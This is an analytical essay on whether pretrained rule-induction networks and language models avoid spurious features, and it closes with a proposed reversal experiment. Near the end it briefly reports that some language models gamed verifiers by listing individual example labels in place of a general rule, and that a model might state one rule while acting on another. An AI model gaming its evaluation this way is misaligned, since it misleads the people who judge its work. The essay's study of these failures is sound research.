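Rule learners in the 1990s used the order of the examples to solve a similar problem. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) studies learners that receive examples one at a time, predict each label and then receive the correct one. The correct rule depends on a hidden context, such as the season in weather forecasting, which stays the same for a while and then changes.

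The FLORA programs keep a DNF rule that fits a window of recent examples. They add each new example to the window and use rules of thumb to decide how many old ones to drop. If recent accuracy is below 70% and falling, or the rule has become too complicated for the number of examples it covers, they shorten the window by 20%. Otherwise, they keep the window about the same size if the rule fits well and let it grow if it doesn't. They also set aside clauses that an example in the window contradicts, and restore them if that example leaves the window.

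Widmer and Kubat tested this on objects described by size, colour and shape. The correct rule changed every 40 examples, from "small AND red" to "green OR circular" to "medium OR large". Accuracy fell sharply at each change but soon returned to nearly 100%. A later version of their program stored old rules and tried them again when it detected a change, so it usually recovered faster when a context returned. It typically stored between four and seven rules for the three contexts.

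In *Extracting Hidden Context*, Harries, Sammut and Horn (1998) developed algorithms for contexts that show up in time or spatial attributes and applied the approach to controlling a flight simulator.

These programs use information that pooled data lack, namely that neighbouring examples usually come from the same environment. However, FLORA looks for the rule that works now, which may use a spurious feature. If colour's agreement with the label rose from 80% to 90%, accuracy would never fall below 70%, so a drop in accuracy would not reveal the change. If the agreement then fell to 10%, the program would quickly detect the change, discard the old examples and learn that green now means positive. That rule would be right 90% of the time until the next change. The approach suits a forecaster who learns the right answer soon after each prediction, but not a hospital that needs a reliable rule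 before it changes anyone's treatment.

### What shuffling leaves of the two halves

The Neural Rule Inducer's practice tables initially have this kind of order, because the planted features reverse halfway through, but Phua's program then shuffles the rows. The network could not have used the order anyway, because its description of each example contains the label and the literal values but not the row's position.

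After shuffling, the three planted features together are independent of the label and of the features in the rule. For each row, the program draws them using only the label and the half. If *s* is a pattern of values for the three planted features, *x* the values of the other features and *y* the label, then

P(s | x, y) = ½P₁(s | y) + ½P₂(s | y),

where P₁ and P₂ are the distributions in the two halves. The other features *x* do not appear on the right. Going from a positive to a negative label swaps P₁ and P₂, which leaves the average unchanged.

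| Planted features that are true | Positives, first half | Positives, second half | Positives, pooled | Negatives, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.3% | 2.7% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| one particular feature only | 14.7% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| two particular features only | 6.3% | 14.7% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| all three | 2.7% | 34.3% | 18.5% | 18.5% |

This goes further than the result Phua states, which is that each planted feature on its own is independent of the label. No combination of planted features, with or without the features in the rule, helps to predict the label of a row. (The argument assumes halves of equal size. With an odd number of rows they differ by one, and the remaining association is negligible.)

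Coin flips would give 12.5% for every pattern, so the table does contain one trace of the halves. The planted features tend to be all true or all false together. For any two of them, the covariance is

½(0.3² + 0.7²) − 0.5² = 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04 = (0.5 − 0.3)².

The covariance of two unrelated coin-flip columns averages zero, but in a table of M rows it has a standard deviation of about 0.25/√M, which is 0.036 for 48 rows and 0.051 for 24. The trace is therefore about as large as the noise. A table of 36 rows with nine ordinary and three planted features has 66 pairs of columns. Of the 63 unrelated pairs, about 11 will have a covariance of 0.04 or more by chance.

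The network's summary of each literal makes the trace harder to find because it averages the absolute covariance over all the other literals. In the same table, the two other planted features raise this average by about 0.0025, while chance makes it vary by about 0.007. A signed average over the same literals contains no trace at all, because each column's covariance cancels against that of its negation.

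Covariances within a class can even be misleading. If the rule is "a AND b", the covariance of *a* and *b* among the negative examples is −0.11, nearly three times the size of the trace left by the planted features. A network that learned to use such covariances might therefore treat a large one as a sign that a literal belongs to the rule.

Phua expects the network to detect that a planted feature works for only half of the examples, but a coin flip also agrees with the label in about half of the rows. The network can tell a planted feature from a coin flip only by comparing it with the other planted features, which is unreliable in tables this small. It could in principle make this comparison through attention, but this would help little because the planted features carry no information about the label. Recognising them helps only when one agrees with the label by chance, which coin flips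 do about as often.

### An association that survives pooling

Unlike the planted features, colour is still associated with the label when the environments are pooled. If a feature agrees with the label at rates r₁ and r₂ in two halves of equal size, its pooled agreement is (r₁ + r₂)/2. Phua's program always uses two rates that sum to 1, so the pooled agreement is 50% whatever rate the user chooses. Colour's rates of 80% and 90% sum to 1.7, so the program never plants such a feature, and one almost never arises by chance.

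A longer table can help reveal spurious features whose rates change together, because they leave a trace like the one above, but the table may need many rows. Suppose there are two spurious features, and each agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The covariance between whether one is right and whether the other is right is then 0.05² = 0.0025, and it would take about 10,000 rows for this to reach twice its sampling error. Even then, the trace does not prove that the features are spurious, because stable features can also be related to each other. When colour is the only spurious feature, there is no second one to compare it with.

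### Pretraining as the missing assumption

The best defence of pretraining is that it can supply an assumption the data lack. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024) examined this idea in a related problem in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*. They trained a network to read a table of two variables and output which causes the other. This is impossible without assumptions, because a model in which X causes Y can produce the same data as one in which Y causes X. Yet such networks had already scored well on artificial benchmarks.

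Montagna and colleagues trained the network on 15,000 artificial tables at a time, with 1,500 rows each. Its error was mostly close to zero on new tables from the same class of causal models, but the network did not generalise to classes with unfamiliar equations or noise. Training it on several classes together made it work on a wider range of tables. They conclude that the training tables act as a prior, a set of assumptions about which causal models are likely. The network succeeds when this prior fits the new data and makes the direction of cause identifiable.

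The same reasoning applies to processes A and B. Suppose a generator produces tables from both, and scores the network on queries in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time. Under process A, "shape" is then right for 75% of the queries and "colour" for 50%. Under process B, "shape" is right for 50% and "colour" for 85%. If a share π of these tables come from process A, the best predictor uses shape when

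0.75π + 0.50(1 − π) > 0.50π + 0.85(1 − π),

which means when π is above about 58%. A network trained this way could correctly choose shape on real data like Colored MNIST, even though the pooled data alone don't justify that choice. It would do so because the generator made process A more common, and it would be wrong on every real table that came from process B.

The generator behind the Neural Rule Inducer builds in a different assumption, that a literal strongly associated with the label belongs to the rule. This assumption favours colour over shape. The generator suits real tables whose spurious features cancel out, as its planted ones do. For example, two equally large hospitals might record the same yes/no field with opposite codes, so the field looks irrelevant in the pooled data. Training on small tables with extra columns could help the network ignore such a field, but many ordinary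 rule learners would ignore it too.

Phua could change the generator to plant features whose association persists after pooling, and score the rules on examples where the association does not hold. The generator's designer would then have to decide what such features look like and how often the spurious feature is the better predictor in the tables the network will be given. A mistake in these choices could lead to large errors, since the learner that Harutyunyan and colleagues trained not to rely on one background followed an unfamiliar one almost without exception. Still, a generator has one practical advantage over environment labels or causal graphs, because its designer makes these choices once instead of for every table.

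## Do the tests show that induced rules ignore spurious features?

The Neural Rule Inducer's practice tasks don't clearly train it to leave out a feature like colour. It might still do so, since networks sometimes acquire abilities their training wasn't designed to produce, but we can only find out by testing the finished network. Phua tested it on added features, rule recovery, label noise and 14 real tables.

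### The test with added features

In the most direct test of spurious features, Phua added 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 features to artificial tasks with a hidden rule that didn't depend on them. Each added feature was true with probability ρ for positive examples and 1 − ρ for negative ones, so it matched the label with probability ρ, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting. With 32 added features, it was 97.6% at ρ = 0.9 and 96.7% at ρ = 0.1. Phua attributes this to the model learning to ignore the added features.

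The added features keep the same association in every row, unlike the planted features in the practice tasks, so they remain predictive in the pooled data, as colour does.

A feature that agrees with the label at a rate of 0.1 is as predictive as one that agrees at a rate of 0.9, because the network can negate literals. If *s* agrees with the label 10% of the time, "not *s*" agrees 90% of the time. At a rate of 0.5, each added feature matches the label only by chance. There is then no association to reverse, so that setting tests only whether the network ignores irrelevant features. Ignoring 32 random columns is still a useful ability, since no practice table had more than 15 columns in total.

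In the test Phua describes, the added features agree with the label at the same rate, ρ, when the rule is scored as when the network learned it. Phua does not describe a *reversal test*, in which the learned rule stays fixed while the rate changes from ρ to 1 − ρ. The public code probably doesn't show what else the test involved because, according to the model card, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)*, the full evaluation program is private and the public script evaluates the network on the UCI tables.

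### Why high accuracy cannot settle the matter

Consider a rule built only from three added features, which is true when at least two of them are:

(s₁ AND s₂) OR (s₁ AND s₃) OR (s₂ AND s₃).

If the three features err independently, this rule is right with probability

ρ³ + 3ρ²(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, the rule's accuracy is 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2%. After a reversal, it is 0.001 + 0.027, or 2.8%. The rule is unrelated to the hidden rule, yet its accuracy before the reversal is almost the same as the 97.6% that Phua reports.

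With 32 added features, a rule can do even better. The network can output up to eight clauses of four literals each, which is just enough to use every added feature once. The table compares such a rule with three others, assuming the hidden rule is "a AND b", which makes a quarter of the labels positive.

| Rule | Test, ρ = 0.9 | After reversal | Test, ρ = 0.7 | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
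| a AND b | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a AND b AND s | 97.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| at least two of s₁, s₂, s₃ | 97.2% | 2.8% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| eight clauses, each with four different added features | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 92.5% | 9.9% |

Some settings are more informative than others. With four added features at a rate of 0.7, no rule built from them alone could exceed about 85% accuracy in this example, so an accuracy above 92% would show that the network had used the hidden rule's features. It could still have included an added feature, as "a AND b AND s" does. Interpreting the accuracy also requires knowing the share of positive labels, which Phua does not report for this test. For example, if the hidden rule is a single clause of four literals, a rule that always answers "no" is right 94% of the time.

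The network may well have found "a AND b" in many of these tasks, because that rule is short and makes no errors. But many other rules can also fit a small table. In a table of 36 rows, the average size in training, a given two-of-three rule at ρ = 0.9 has a 36% chance of fitting every row. There are 4,960 ways to choose three features out of 32, so about 1,800 such rules would fit the table perfectly. Each added feature also predicts the label better on its own than the correct ones do, agreeing with it 90% of the time, compared with 75% for *a*.

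There is weak evidence that the rules used the added features. Accuracy was 97.6% with 32 added features at a rate of 0.9, but 92.3% in the label-noise test described below when there was no noise. If the two tests used similar tasks, then adding the features raised accuracy, which could not have happened if the rules ignored them. The tasks may have differed, though.

### Recovering the hidden rule

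Checking whether the learned rule is logically equivalent to the hidden one is a stricter test than measuring accuracy. An equivalent rule cannot depend on an added feature, even if that feature's association with the label changes. Phua reports equivalence for tables with 12 features, but only accuracy for tables with added features. Each combination of clause count and clause length had ten runs, with 200 random rules per run.

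| Hidden rule | Logically equivalent rule found |
|---|---|
| 1 clause of 1 literal | 99.5% |
| 1 clause of 2 literals | 91.5% |
| 1 clause of 3 literals | 81.7% |
| 4 clauses of 1 literal | 34.2% |
| 4 clauses of 3 literals | 24.0% |

The network is good at recovering single clauses but usually fails to recover rules with four. Even so, its accuracy stayed between 85% and 100% throughout. For example, if the hidden rule is "a OR b OR c OR d" and the network returns "a OR b OR c", it errs only when *d* is true and the other three are false. That happens in one case out of 16, so the accuracy is still about 94%. In the test with added features, the network could likewise have scored high with rules that differ from the hidden ones.

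### Label noise

Phua also flipped some of the labels at random and compared the network with RIPPER and a decision tree.

| Learner | No flipped labels | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Rule Inducer | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| RIPPER | 98.4% | 70.3% |
| Decision tree | 100% | 69.9% |

The network overtook the other two at around 15% noise. The tree used its software's default settings, which let it grow until it fits every example it can. A tree that memorised every label would also score 100% and about 70% if its predictions on its training rows were compared with the original labels. The result therefore shows that the network memorises fewer wrong labels than an unrestricted tree, which is an advantage in small tables.

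Random label flips do not favour any feature, so on their own they do not test robustness to distribution shift. They would be relevant if combined with the added features. If 30% of the labels were flipped and each added feature then matched the resulting labels 90% of the time, the hidden rule would match 70% of the labels and a single added feature would match 90%. This would recreate the colour-and-shape problem. Phua ran the two tests separately, so the labels were clean when the features were added, and the hidden rule predicted them perfectly.

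### Fourteen real tables

On 14 tables from the UCI repository, the Neural Rule Inducer had a mean accuracy of 69.7%, compared with 75.5% for RIPPER, 81.6% for a neural network that learns a DNF rule separately for each table, and 82.7% for the best method, the Explainable Boosting Machine. The Explainable Boosting Machine builds the same kind of model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to the pneumonia data. The Neural Rule Inducer came first on one table, diabetes, with 68.0%.

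One very low score lowers RIPPER's average. On the hepatitis table, it classified only 20.6% of cases correctly. Two other methods got exactly that share wrong, apparently by always predicting the more common outcome, so RIPPER must have predicted the rarer one for almost everybody. Without this table, RIPPER's mean would be 79.7% and the Neural Rule Inducer's 70.7%.

All the methods had little data to learn from, about 4% of each table according to the model card, but a fifth according to the paper. With a fifth, the released version of the network reached 75.6%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Neural Rule Inducer, because the other methods trained on each table and it did not.

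Like the ablation scores, these accuracies do not measure resistance to spurious features, and the network's low average does not mean that it left them out. One of the rules Phua prints suggests the opposite. It comes from Spambase, a table that records how often certain words appear in emails:

NOT hp AND NOT hpl AND NOT george AND NOT meeting → spam

Each word here stands for a yes/no feature that is true when the word is more frequent than in the median email. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* page explains that "george" indicates a legitimate message because the legitimate messages came from the collectors' own work and personal mail. One of the collectors was called George, and they worked at Hewlett-Packard Labs, so "hp" and "hpl" probably have the same origin. So at least one of the four literals, and probably three, depends on whose mail was collected.

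In someone else's mailbox, most legitimate messages would contain none of these words, and the rule would classify them all as spam. About 39% of the messages in the table are spam, so in a mailbox with the same share of spam and none of the four words, the rule would be right about 39% of the time, compared with the network's 71.9% on Spambase.

Anyone who reads the rule can see the problem, as the first view in this debate predicts. The repository's page describes these words as useful for a personal spam filter, which also supports the view that useful features should stay. A general filter would need to exclude them or learn from a much wider collection of legitimate mail. We cannot tell from one printed rule how often the network selects such features, but the rule shows that the network does not reliably leave them out.

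### Three measures

Researchers have used three kinds of measure to judge whether a learner relies on spurious features.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data | Relying on a spurious feature can raise it | Phua, in all the tests above; Godon and colleagues, on real tables; Bouadi and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Accuracy after the association changes or reverses | It misses features whose association the tester leaves unchanged | Arjovsky and colleagues; Creager and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Du and colleagues, as true positive rates |
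| Count of spurious literals | It needs a list of them, and it also counts literals that have no effect | Godon and colleagues, in simulations and, using lists of plausible causes, on real tables |

Most of the studies in the second row tested neural networks that do not output rules. Ordinary rule learners did poorly on both of the stronger measures. The rules that Du and colleagues printed lost most of their true positives after the change, and the ordinary learners in Godon and colleagues' simulation never relied on the true causes alone.

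A literal count and a reversal test can disagree, so it helps to have both. For the ionosphere table, Phua prints a rule of this form:

(p AND q AND r AND t) OR (p AND q AND r)

The first clause is redundant, because the second is true whenever the first is. If *t* were spurious, a simple count would include it, but reversing its association would change no prediction. Removing redundant clauses and literals before counting solves this problem. The two tests also disagree when a spurious literal belongs to a clause that almost never decides the outcome. The count includes the literal, but the reversal test shows that it does little harm.

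On real data, counting the spurious features in a rule also misses other features that stand in for them. If an analyst marks "asthma" as spurious and the rule uses "wheezing" instead, the count is zero even though the rule may rely on the same pattern. A test in a new environment can detect this if the link between wheezing and survival changes there too.

### Language models that write rules

Language models can also write rules from examples. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a language model examples with a planted spurious feature, ask it for a rule, and then reverse the association. The closest is OpenHypBench, a benchmark introduced in *Searching for What Matters* (2026).

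OpenHypBench contains 15 artificial tables with 53 to 65 features and between one and ten million rows each. The feature names and ranges come from real tables on subjects such as health and finance, but a hidden causal model generates the rows. A system receives a table and an outcome and has to propose hypotheses about what affects the outcome, including each effect's direction, size and any conditions. The causal models contain 351 effects to find across the 15 tables.

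Some of the features are decoys. A decoy shares a hidden or visible cause with a feature that affects the outcome, so it is correlated with the outcome without affecting it. Decoys are a good model of spurious features because this correlation would change in an environment where the shared cause worked differently. To check a hypothesis about a feature, the benchmark sets that feature to different values in the causal model and recomputes the outcome for 60,000 simulated cases. Changing a decoy doesn't change the outcome, so the check rejects a hypothesis that a decoy affects it.

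All the language-model systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Precision is the share of a system's hypotheses that passed the check, and recall is the share of the planted effects that the system found.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking features by correlation | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Language model with summaries and 1,000 rows, no code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| The same, plus a ranking of predictive features | 0.20 | 0.40 |
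| Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs its own analyses | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| HypAgent, the system built for the benchmark | 0.47 | 0.51 |

More than half of the best system's hypotheses failed. A hypothesis also fails if it states the wrong direction or misjudges the size of the effect by more than 10%, so the failure rate does not show how often the system named a decoy. *Searching for What Matters* analyses the effects that HypAgent missed, but does not count the false hypotheses that named a decoy.

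To guard against decoys, HypAgent estimates a feature's effect again before accepting a hypothesis, holding constant the 12 features most strongly correlated with that feature. It rejects the hypothesis if the remaining effect is two percentage points or less. This check can catch a decoy when the shared cause is among those 12 features, but it would not catch colour in the colour-and-shape example, because colour still predicts the label when shape is held constant. Removing the whole refinement stage, which includes this check and also works out the conditions and size of each effect, lowered precision from 0.47 to 0.16.

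The feature names may have helped as well. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the planted effects and was required to make them plausible for each table's subject. A system could therefore guess some of them from the names, which may be partly why the model without code found a third of them. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, warns more generally that a model may already have learned the rule it is meant to discover in a test.

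Other recent tests of language models include parts of a reversal test. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted spurious features in 10% or 90% of the training data, for example by making the presence of a date correlate with correct answers. It then tested the models on data where the pattern did not hold. However, the models only answered questions and did not produce rules.

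Tests that ask for rules mostly vary things other than spurious features. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) varied the number of rules, the wording of the examples and the share of flipped labels (up to 20%). *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) scored hypotheses for simplicity as well as accuracy, but this scoring would not penalise a short rule based on a spurious feature.

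Their scoring methods could still be useful. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) runs each formula a model writes on every object in the task, so a computer can check all its predictions. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model judges whether the stated rule matches the true one. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) records whether the hypothesis covers the same cases as the true rule, only some of them, all of them plus others, or a partly different set. This method would distinguish "a AND b AND s", which covers only some of the right cases, from the two-of-three rule, which covers a partly different set.

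*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) scores a model's stated rule separately from its behaviour in a text game. Separate scores matter because a model might state the stable rule and still act on the spurious one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that some models listed the labels of individual examples instead of finding a general rule, so scoring a model only on the examples it was given is especially unreliable.

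### A decisive experiment

Phua has released the trained network, so a first test would not require training a new one. Anyone could generate tables with added features at a rate of 0.9, save the rules the network returns, and score them on new rows with a rate of 0.1. This would show whether the current network relies on such features, but not whether planting features in its training data made any difference.

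A researcher could answer that by training the three versions already proposed for the missing ablation, plus a fourth to test whether a different kind of practice would work.

| Version | Extra columns in the practice tables | Rows used for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | the same rows |
| Coin flips | three coin-flip columns | the same rows |
| Reversing | Phua's three planted features, which agree with the label 30% and 70% of the time in the two halves | the same rows |
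| Persistent | three features that agree with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two halves | new rows, where they agree 50% of the time |

All four versions would then take the same test:

1. Generate 2,000 tables, each with a hidden rule and several added features that agree with the label 80% of the time in one half and 90% in the other.
2. Leave the labels clean in half of the tables. In the rest, flip 25% of the labels before generating the added features, so that these features predict the label better than the hidden rule does.
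3. Shuffle the rows, give each table to every version of the network, and save the printed rules.
4. Score each rule on new rows in which the added features agree with the label 85%, 50% and 15% of the time.
5. Remove redundant clauses and literals from each rule, and count the literals that still use an added feature.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with ten separately trained copies of each version.

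If Phua's central idea is right, the reversing version should use fewer added features than the coin-flip version and lose less accuracy when those features' association reverses. If only the persistent version improves, the network can learn some resistance to the added features but needs different practice tasks.

In the tables with clean labels, the hidden rule fits perfectly, so a good learner has a reason to prefer it. When the labels are noisy, the pooled data alone cannot justify that preference. A learner that does well on the noisy tables should therefore do badly on mirror-image tables, in which the added features are stable and the hidden rule changes. The experiment should include mirror-image tables, because without them a learned preference for the weaker predictor could be mistaken for a general ability to recognise spurious features.

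Running RIPPER and the Set Covering Machine on the same tables would show whether the network does better than ordinary rule learners. The Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine could also be run on them, with the two halves marked. Its tests need many examples, so this comparison should also include tables with thousands of rows.

Two thousand tables are enough to detect fairly small differences. If 25% of one version's rules used an added feature and 20% of another's did, the difference would be nearly four standard errors. Comparing the ten copies would show whether the difference also exceeds the variation between training runs. The 40 training runs would take about 100 minutes on the graphics card that Phua used.

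Language models could also be tested by having them write a DNF rule for a computer to score in the same way. Each table should appear once with neutral column names such as "x7" and once with meaningful ones. A model that excludes an added feature only when its name looks suspicious is relying on prior knowledge of the world, as the Pittsburgh doctors did with asthma.
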